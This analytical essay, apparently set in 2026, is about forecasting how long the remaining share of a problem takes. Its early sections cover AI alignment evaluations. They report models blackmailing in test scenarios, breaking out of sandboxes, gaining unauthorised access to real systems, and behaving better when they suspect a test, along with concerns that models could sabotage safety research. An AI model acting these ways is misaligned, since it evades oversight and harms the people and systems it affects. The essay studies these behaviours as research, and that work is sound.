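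This also happened in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had trained on scenarios like the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

In one experiment, other text unlike the test also cut the blackmail rate, from 65 to 19 percent. It combined documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act, with stories about well-behaved AIs. Kutasov and colleagues think teaching the reasons for good behaviour works better than showing examples of it. They don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they warn that even the wider audit covers a finite set of failures.

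In a related experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different intended values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. Both sets of values were compatible with good behaviour on the alignment training examples, so a test that resembled those examples might not have distinguished the models.

Fixes for known failures can work well beyond the cases they were developed on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

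Chen and colleagues report progress as "safety headroom closed", the share of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one. A model that improves from 60 to 90 percent has closed 75 percent of its headroom. The measure is sensible for one known failure, but the total leaves out any failure without a benchmark. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging", even though common failures can be counted.

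In December 2026, seven months after the study of ethical advice, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two reports are compatible, since the earlier one found that some methods generalized further than others but didn't show that any generalized everywhere. A forecaster should still give much more weight to a falling failure rate on tests that the developers kept out of training.

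### A model that suspects a test

Keeping a test out of training doesn't help if the model recognises it as a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent, the best possible result, on Anthropic's misalignment tests in 2025. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* attributes this to the model having become much better at recognising when it was being tested.

Claude Mythos 5.2 raises the same problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5 and 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5. It also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test.

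Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice the model made in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5.

To estimate how much this might matter, we can assume a bad case in which a model never misbehaves when awareness of a test shapes its choices. If the audit percentages also applied in the sandbox, the rate in the other scenarios would be 3.1/0.57, or 5.4 percent, for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3/0.64, or 5.2 percent, for Opus 5.5, so the two models would swap ranks. But awareness at this level could not explain most of the improvement since Mythos 5. Even if Mythos 5 had never suspected a test, becoming aware in 43 percent of scenarios would have lowered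 its rate only from 39 to 22 percent.

The UK AI Security Institute found much more suspicion. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. If the same were true in the sandbox, and every such thought prevented misbehaviour, a model as badly behaved as Mythos 5 would score 1.6 percent. This is an extreme case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought. Still, the improvement could be mostly real or mostly an effect of suspicion, and the published rates aren't enough to tell which.

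Suspicion of being tested might even raise the measured failure rate, if a model treats the sandbox as a game in which breaking the rules hurts nobody. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. One way to estimate it is to rerun the tests while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic's interpretability team did something like this for Sonnet 4.5 by steering the model's internal activity.

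Anthropic's overall estimate of risk rose between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, even though the sandbox rate fell. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because Anthropic was more uncertain after incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic has described four of these incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed, though he thinks such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes".

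### How much of alignment is left

Researchers who agree about how current models behave can still disagree about how much work remains. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, calls most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He expects developers to be able to train away failures they can easily detect. But he worries about overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, because people could not recognise such systems' mistakes or deceptions by reading a transcript. He says the field has "not really" encountered that problem yet.

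He says much the same about making models behave well for the right reasons. Some models have pretended to be aligned, but they were easy to catch because they wrote down their bad reasoning and fell for made-up scenarios. He thinks the greatest danger is that training on long projects, such as running a company, will reward models for gathering resources and power. He writes that we have "pretty much yet to really meaningfully encounter" this problem.

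Commenting on Hubinger's post, Adrià Garriga-Alonso replied that alignment is "on track to a solution". His main reason is that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", just as engineers learn from a bridge that falls. He also expects each aligned model to help monitor and train the next one, which will be only slightly smarter. Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope and that it might work.

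Hubinger and another commenter disagree partly about the size of the gap between one model and the next. Hubinger argued that progress is exponential, so the gap keeps growing. The other commenter objected that this depends on the unit. If three successive models have time horizons of one, two and four hours, the gap grows from one hour to two, but each model's horizon is still double the last. The commenter added that progress has been roughly linear on an index built from benchmark scores. Hubinger answered that the relevant task is overseeing a smarter system, and that this task may not divide into smaller pieces as a long software job does. None of these units measures how hard oversight is, so extrapolating from them is a weak basis for forecasting alignment.

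The two also disagree about whether developers will get to learn from their failures. Hubinger thinks a misaligned model could sabotage safety research, or align its successor to itself instead of to people, long before it could seize power directly. Developers might not notice such a failure. Garriga-Alonso thinks an older, trusted model would have plenty of time to examine the new one, and that the new model's written reasoning or internal activity would reveal its misalignment.

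Some of the evidence since then supports Hubinger's concern about detection. Lindsey cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Both weaken the argument that developers would notice if a model had hidden goals, though neither shows that any model has them.

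In another thread under the post, a much more pessimistic commenter told Hubinger that he was not "more than one millionth of the way" to giving Claude humane preferences. The figure was a judgement rather than a measurement, and it referred to a different goal, which was for a vastly more capable Claude to want what people would want after a similar change. Claude could behave well in every current test and still be close to zero on that scale.

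Hubinger doesn't think failure is the most likely outcome. In early 2024 he gave a 10 to 15 percent chance of catastrophe from training that brings out misaligned characters, and 20 to 25 percent from training on long projects. By late 2025 he had lowered his estimate of a third risk, from the first stage of training alone, to between 1 and 5 percent. If the three risks are independent and he still held the 2024 figures, the midpoints of his ranges give about a 34 percent chance that at least one leads to catastrophe.

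Models that researchers deliberately misalign could provide some of the missing evidence early. Hubinger wants to use them to study training on long projects before companies do much of it, since researchers who built in a flaw know what their tests should find. Garriga-Alonso points to experiments in which people with weaker AI assistants successfully supervised a stronger misaligned model. But he concedes that a proper test of this approach may have to wait for models smarter than people.

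## What the cases share and how to model what remains

In alignment, researchers can't yet agree on what is left to do. Other problems have had a fixed list of items and a public score, and forecasters still got the dates wrong.

| Problem | What people counted | Total known? | What remained | Could the old method reach it? | Forecast dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip projects | Work reported done | No | Undiscovered rework | Yes | Too early |
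| Self-driving cars | Miles per disengagement | No | Rare situations and fixes that failed | Partly | Too early |
| Human genome | Bases read | Yes, roughly | Long repeats | No | Too late at first, then too early |
| Genetics of height | Variance explained | As an estimate | Thousands of weaker variants | Mostly, with far larger samples | Too early |
| Neural networks | Variance explained | Yes | Rare features, and errors that wider autoencoders leave | Partly | Not yet clear |
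| Benchmarks with faulty keys | Questions answered | Yes | Hard questions and wrong keys | Only the hard questions | Too late for the sound questions |
| FrontierMath | Problems solved | Yes | Harder problems, some of them faulty | Yes, with better models | Too late |
| AI agents | Success on tasks of a given length | No | Random slips and steps agents can't do | Retries fix only the slips | Too late at 50 percent, unknown at 99 |
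| AI research | Share of tasks or working time | No | Judgement and checking | Unknown | Not yet clear |
| Alignment | Misbehaviour in tests | No | Rare failures and ones that tests don't provoke | Unknown | Not yet clear |

The genome and FrontierMath both had a known total, but the last 8 percent of the genome took 19 years, while AI went from almost none of FrontierMath to nearly all of it in less than two years. A better predictor than the total is whether the method people were already scaling up worked on the remainder. Short reads did not work on the genome's long repeats, while better models of the same general kind solved harder mathematics problems.

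Where the method does work, the wait depends on how unequal the items are and how fast effort grows. The height studies needed far larger samples for each gain, but they reached their goal in little more than a decade because the samples grew quickly.

The table is a poor guide to how often the last few percent are slow. Several of its cases are well known because a forecast failed, and few people write about a project whose last tenth took a tenth of the time. The cases are more useful for choosing a model.

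### When items differ in difficulty

Suppose every unsolved item has the same fixed hazard, λ, which is the chance per unit of effort that someone solves it. The share still unsolved after *t* units of effort is then e^(−λ*t*). For a problem that is 90 percent done after 10 units, e^(−10λ) is 0.1 and λ is 0.23. The unsolved share falls tenfold with every further 10 units.

Real items differ, so suppose instead that the hazards follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. Its density is proportional to λ^(*k*−1) × e^(−λ/*b*), where *b* sets the scale and *k* the shape. A smaller *k* means a larger share of items with hazards near zero, which are the hard cases. Averaging e^(−λ*t*) over this distribution gives:

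unsolved share = (1 + *bt*)^(−*k*)

This follows from multiplying the density by e^(−λ*t*), the chance that an item with hazard λ is still unsolved at time *t*. The product is a gamma curve with the same shape *k*, but its scale shrinks from *b* to *b*/(1 + *bt*). The area under the curve is proportional to the scale to the power *k*, so it shrinks by a factor of (1 + *bt*)^*k*.

The table fits five models to the same fact, 90 percent done after 10 units of effort.

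| Model | Done after 1 unit | Done after 5 units | Effort to reach 99% | Effort to reach 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 9% | 45% | 11 | 11.1 |
| Equal hazards | 21% | 68% | 20 | 30 |
| Mixed, *k* = 2 | 32% | 77% | 42 | 142 |
| Mixed, *k* = 1 | 47% | 82% | 110 | 1,110 |
| Mixed, *k* = 0.5 | 70% | 86% | 1,010 | 101,010 |

Someone who knows only that the problem is 90 percent done can't choose between 11 units and 1,010. The history helps a lot, though. If 70 percent of the items were solved in the first tenth of the effort, solving the rest will probably be very slow.

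In the mixed model, the average hazard of the unsolved items falls to *kb*/(1 + *bt*) because the easy items are solved first, even though nobody gets worse at the work. When the problem is 90 percent done, the average remaining item is 10 times as hard as the average item at the start if *k* is 1, and 100 times as hard if *k* is 0.5.

AI systems that retry mathematics problems show this pattern. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts by a family of small language models at 128 problems. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls exponentially. The failure rate on each problem followed this rule, but the average over all the problems fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of *n*.

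They proved that a power law with exponent *b* appears only if the number of problems with very small *p* follows *p*^(*b*−1). The gamma distribution has the same form near zero, with *k* in place of *b*. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) gets a similar slow decline from another distribution of difficulty, so the result doesn't depend on the gamma distribution.

This suggests forecasting from how difficulty varies across problems instead of extending the average curve. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated each problem's success rate, fitted a distribution to those rates, and calculated the average curve from it. A thousand attempts per problem are too few to distinguish a success rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million, but one can count the problems with no successes and make the distribution match that count. On artificial data with a known answer, this method's relative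 error was about a tenth that of the usual curve fit.

The mixed model assumes that every item will eventually be solved. If the method can never solve a share *z* of the items, the unsolved share is *z* + (1 − *z*)(1 + *bt*)^(−*k*), which levels off at *z*. Such a floor is hard to distinguish from a very heavy tail using the score alone, so someone has to look at the items themselves.

It also matters whether a percentage counts faults or failures. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) assumes that a program has a few faults that often cause failures and many that rarely do, which it says agrees with engineering experience. Engineers who fix each fault when it first causes a failure remove the faults that cause frequent failures early. In the gamma model with *k* = 1, fixing 90 percent of the faults this way cuts the failure rate by 99 percent.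 In general, the failure rate falls as (1 + *bt*)^(−(*k*+1)), while the number of remaining faults falls as (1 + *bt*)^(−*k*).

### Nines when effort grows

Engineers' rules of thumb about nines correspond to different cases of this model. Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work corresponds to equal hazards. If each nine takes ten times as much work as the last, *k* is 1. Google's warning that an increment of reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before corresponds to *k* = 0.5.

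The Technium's *The March of Nines* reports the first two rules as workplace folklore. It also predicts that Waymo's next big step will take at least another decade and another $25 billion, about as much as the company has spent so far. If that step is a single nine, the prediction fits neither rule. After three nines, the fourth would cost a third of the total so far if each nine took equal work, and about nine times the total under the tenfold rule.

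In the tail of the mixed model, the unsolved share is close to (*bt*)^(−*k*), so each further nine requires total effort to grow by a factor of 10^(1/*k*), which is log₂(10)/*k*, or about 3.3/*k*, doublings. New AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months, according to Stewart. If the total effort on some problem grew at that pace, each nine would take about 30 months for *k* = 1 and 60 months for *k* = 0.5.

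Nines can therefore arrive at a steady pace even when the tail is heavy. If effort is growing exponentially, a steady pace is evidence that difficulty varies, because with equal hazards every doubling of total effort would double the number of nines, and progress would visibly speed up.

The steady pace lasts only as long as effort keeps growing. Suppose *k* is 1 and total effort has doubled every year, so half of it came in the past year. Reaching the next nine takes nine times as much additional effort as the total so far. That takes 3.3 years if the doubling continues, but 18 years if annual effort stays at last year's level.

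### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Forecasters also need a way to compare the remainder of one benchmark with that of another. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods that testing experts use to compare people who sat different exams, places test-takers and questions on one scale. In its simplest form, the chance of success depends on the gap between ability *θ* and difficulty *d*:

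ln(odds of success) = *a*(*θ* − *d*)

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. The slope *a* determines how quickly that chance rises with ability. For a whole benchmark, *a* is smaller if the questions differ widely in difficulty.

Steadily rising ability then produces an S-shaped curve of scores. If ability rises enough each year to multiply the odds of success by ten, a benchmark score might go from 1 percent to 9, 50, 91 and 99. The yearly gains are 8, 41, 41 and 8 points, although ability grew by the same amount every year. A forecaster who saw only the last two gains might wrongly conclude that AI progress had slowed.

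The mixed-difficulty model gives the same curve when *k* is 1. The unsolved share is then 1/(1 + *bt*), so the odds that an item is solved are *bt*. If total effort *t* grows tenfold a year, the odds also grow tenfold a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used an equation of this kind to combine 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit did not use release dates, yet the estimated abilities of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year, while individual benchmarks saturated. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models had scored well enough on them to show where the steep part of the curve begins.

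Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies the method to a growing set of benchmarks. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Claude Fable 5.2 has since set a record of 174. Extending the 14-point trend from GPT-5 would have given about 168 by November 2026, so progress has been faster than that trend.

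*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, adapts the index to rate individual tasks as well as agents. Ten points on its scale multiply the odds of success by about 2.7. If we ignore run-to-run variation, which the fit also models, an agent passes a task 90 percent of the time when its ability is 22 points above the task's difficulty, and 99 percent of the time when it is 46 points above. Each additional nine (99.9 percent, then 99.99 percent) takes another 23 points. The fit also uses how close a failed run came to the human reference solution, so it can distinguish near misses from runs that were far off.

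METR's time horizons use the same idea, with difficulty measured by how long a task takes people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested whether multiplying task length by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. A flexible curve relating difficulty to task length, fitted to METR's 228 tasks, predicted held-out results better than a straight line. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens any forecast that treats every doubling of the horizon as the same amount of progress.

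A model's overall score can also differ from its scores in particular subjects. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall on Epoch's index, but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, according to Lee. A forecaster interested in the unsolved problems in a software benchmark should use the software engineering score.

### Detecting a change of speed

If ability rises steadily and the difficulties of a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly around their average, the score should take as long to go from 50 to 90 percent as it took to go from 10 to 50. A much slower second half could therefore be a sign that AI progress has slowed.

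Wrong answer keys can make steady progress look like a slowdown. If 6 percent of the keys are wrong, the second half takes about a third longer than the first even when progress is steady. A long tail of hard questions would also lengthen the second half. One benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown. Forecasters would need to see the same pattern on several benchmarks whose answers experts have checked.

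Ho and colleagues instead looked for changes in the speed of progress on the combined scale. In simulations with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of the pace no more than two or three months after it happened. It also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none. If the prior probability of an acceleration were 10 percent and the method caught every real one, a reported acceleration would raise that probability to only about 23 percent.

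Applied to real data, the method detected a 1.95-fold speedup in progress around April 2024. In a later comparison, Epoch AI found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in three of four measures. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. That test also had few early results to compare with.

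### Why early S-curves miss the end

An S-curve fits many finished processes well, so it is tempting to fit one to a process that is still under way. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this usually fails. The standard curve follows

growth per year = *r* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*L*)

where *y* is the current level, *r* the early growth rate and *L* the ceiling. When *y* is 1 percent of *L*, the bracket equals 0.99. If the ceiling were ten times higher, it would equal 0.999. The growth rates differ by less than 1 percent, so ordinary measurement error hides the difference between two very different endings.

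Early fits also tend to underestimate the ceiling. They usually put the midpoint near the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. In one July 2020 study, researchers fitted such a curve to Covid-19 cases and predicted 14.12 million infections in total, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. Forecasters have repeatedly announced an imminent peak in world oil production for the same reason. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless something about the process suggests growth will slow sharply.

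Better software doesn't solve the problem. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow, and that noisier data make this worse. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026) reports that its own method gives a plateau with a narrow margin of error even when the data end while the curve is still rising, so the user gets no warning from the fit.

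In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They found that the midpoint, where such a curve reaches half its ceiling, had already passed on 6 June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later and succeeded about half the time on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, so the ceiling could hardly have been above six hours. In April 2026, even the low end of METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was 8.5 hours.

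The exponential trend was also a poor predictor. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes gives only about four hours by April 2026. Ge and colleagues presented their curve as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast, and accepted that exponential growth might continue.

They also fitted a more elaborate model, in which ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic model and one for reasoning. It follows METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR's reliable data stop too early to test that prediction, but the record score of 174 on Epoch's index doesn't look like a plateau.

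S-curves are safer for benchmark scores, because forecasters don't have to guess the ceiling from the trend. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fits S-curves that end at 100 percent, checks the approach on past results, and applies it to SWE-bench Verified, among other benchmarks. OpenAI's later audit suggests that 100 percent was too high for SWE-bench Verified, so forecasters still have to check the ceiling before fitting the curve.

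### Changes of method

Even if its date is wrong, the two-part model is useful because it implies that several S-curves multiplied together can look like one exponential, as long as each new one starts before the last levels off. A forecaster who extends the exponential is therefore assuming that new methods will keep arriving in time, while one who extends only the latest S-curve is assuming there will be no new methods.

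Ho and colleagues tested their straight-line forecast as if they had made it in September 2024, just before reasoning models spread. It slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date because it was the worst case, so the small error is encouraging.

Erdil argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, and badly for tasks it can't do at all. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do mentioned neither programming nor mathematics. For tasks AI can't do yet, Erdil would instead estimate the difficulty from the computing power and data a human brain uses. Those estimates are very rough, but extrapolating from a series of zeros gives no date at all. New methods can also take a long time to arrive, as the genome's 16 years of little progress showed, so forecasters should allow for a long wait as well as a sudden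 jump.

### A procedure for forecasting the remainder

These steps should suit most problems that people describe with a percentage:

1. Define the total. Write down what the percentage is a share of, and whether new items can still appear.
2. Sample the remainder and classify it. Separate faulty items from those the current method sometimes solves and those it never does, and check some of the successes too.
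3. Estimate the unseen cases. Count the kinds of failure that have appeared only once, or, if one bad case could outweigh all the rest, extrapolate from the riskiest cases.
4. Choose a scale. Effort is best for schedules, odds for scores that go from low to high, and the failure rate for systems that already work well.
5. Compare several models. Fit each to older data and see how well it predicts the newer data.
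6. Give a change of method its own probability, instead of hiding it in the trend.
7. Set the required level by use.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 bookkeeping tasks, drawn at random from the records of accounting firms. The best AI agent completes 90 percent of them, up from 72 percent a year ago. If its score kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100 percent in under seven months.

Experts check the 100 failures and a random 100 of the successes, without knowing which are which. The answer key is wrong for 40 of the failures. Another 45 are tasks the agent completes on some attempts, and the last 15 depend on handwritten receipts that it never reads correctly. The experts find no faults in the sampled successes, though by the 3/*n* rule up to 3 percent of all successes could still be faulty.

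That leaves 960 sound tasks, of which the agent completes 900, or 93.75 percent. If all of last year's successes were on sound tasks, the figure then was 75 percent. The odds of success have therefore risen fivefold in a year, from 3:1 to 15:1.

Twelve of the 60 real failures, or 1.25 percent of the 960 tasks, have a cause that appears only once. Even if developers fix every cause they have seen, about one new task in 80 will fail for some other reason, so a near-perfect score on this benchmark would overstate the agent's reliability at work.

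Suppose developers' total effort on such tasks also grew fivefold over the year. With equal hazards, the failure rate would have fallen from 25 percent to 0.1 percent, so the forecaster can reject that model. The mixed model with *k* = 1 fits exactly. Two scores aren't enough to test a model with two parameters, but if effort also grew fivefold the year before, the mixed model implies a score of 37.5 percent two years ago, which the forecaster can check against the actual score.

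| Assumption | Time to reach 99% of sound tasks |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 months |
| Mixed difficulty, total effort keeps growing fivefold a year | 14 months |
| Mixed difficulty, total effort doubles every year | 33 months |
| Mixed difficulty, yearly effort stays at last year's level | 7 years |

The handwritten receipts complicate all four dates. To reach 99 percent, the agent can fail at most nine of the 960 tasks, but it currently can't do 15 of them because it can't read the receipts. Suppose the forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that an agent able to read the receipts arrives within 14 months and, if it does, a 50 percent chance that the other failures decline on schedule. The chance of reaching 99 percent within 14 months is then 30 percent, and reporting that chance is more informative than giving the date alone.

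Whether 99 percent is the right target depends on who uses the agent. Suppose a firm has 1,000 such tasks a month, and each takes a bookkeeper 30 minutes to do or three minutes to check. With today's agent, the bookkeeper would spend 50 hours checking and about 31 redoing failures, instead of 500 hours doing everything by hand, so the firm could start using the agent now.

If the firm wants the agent to make payments that nobody checks, a 99 percent success rate still means ten wrong payments a month. If the firm will accept only one, the agent needs a 99.9 percent success rate. To confirm that rate, the firm would have to see about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure, three times as many as the benchmark contains. It would also have to test work the benchmark leaves out, such as questioning a suspicious invoice.
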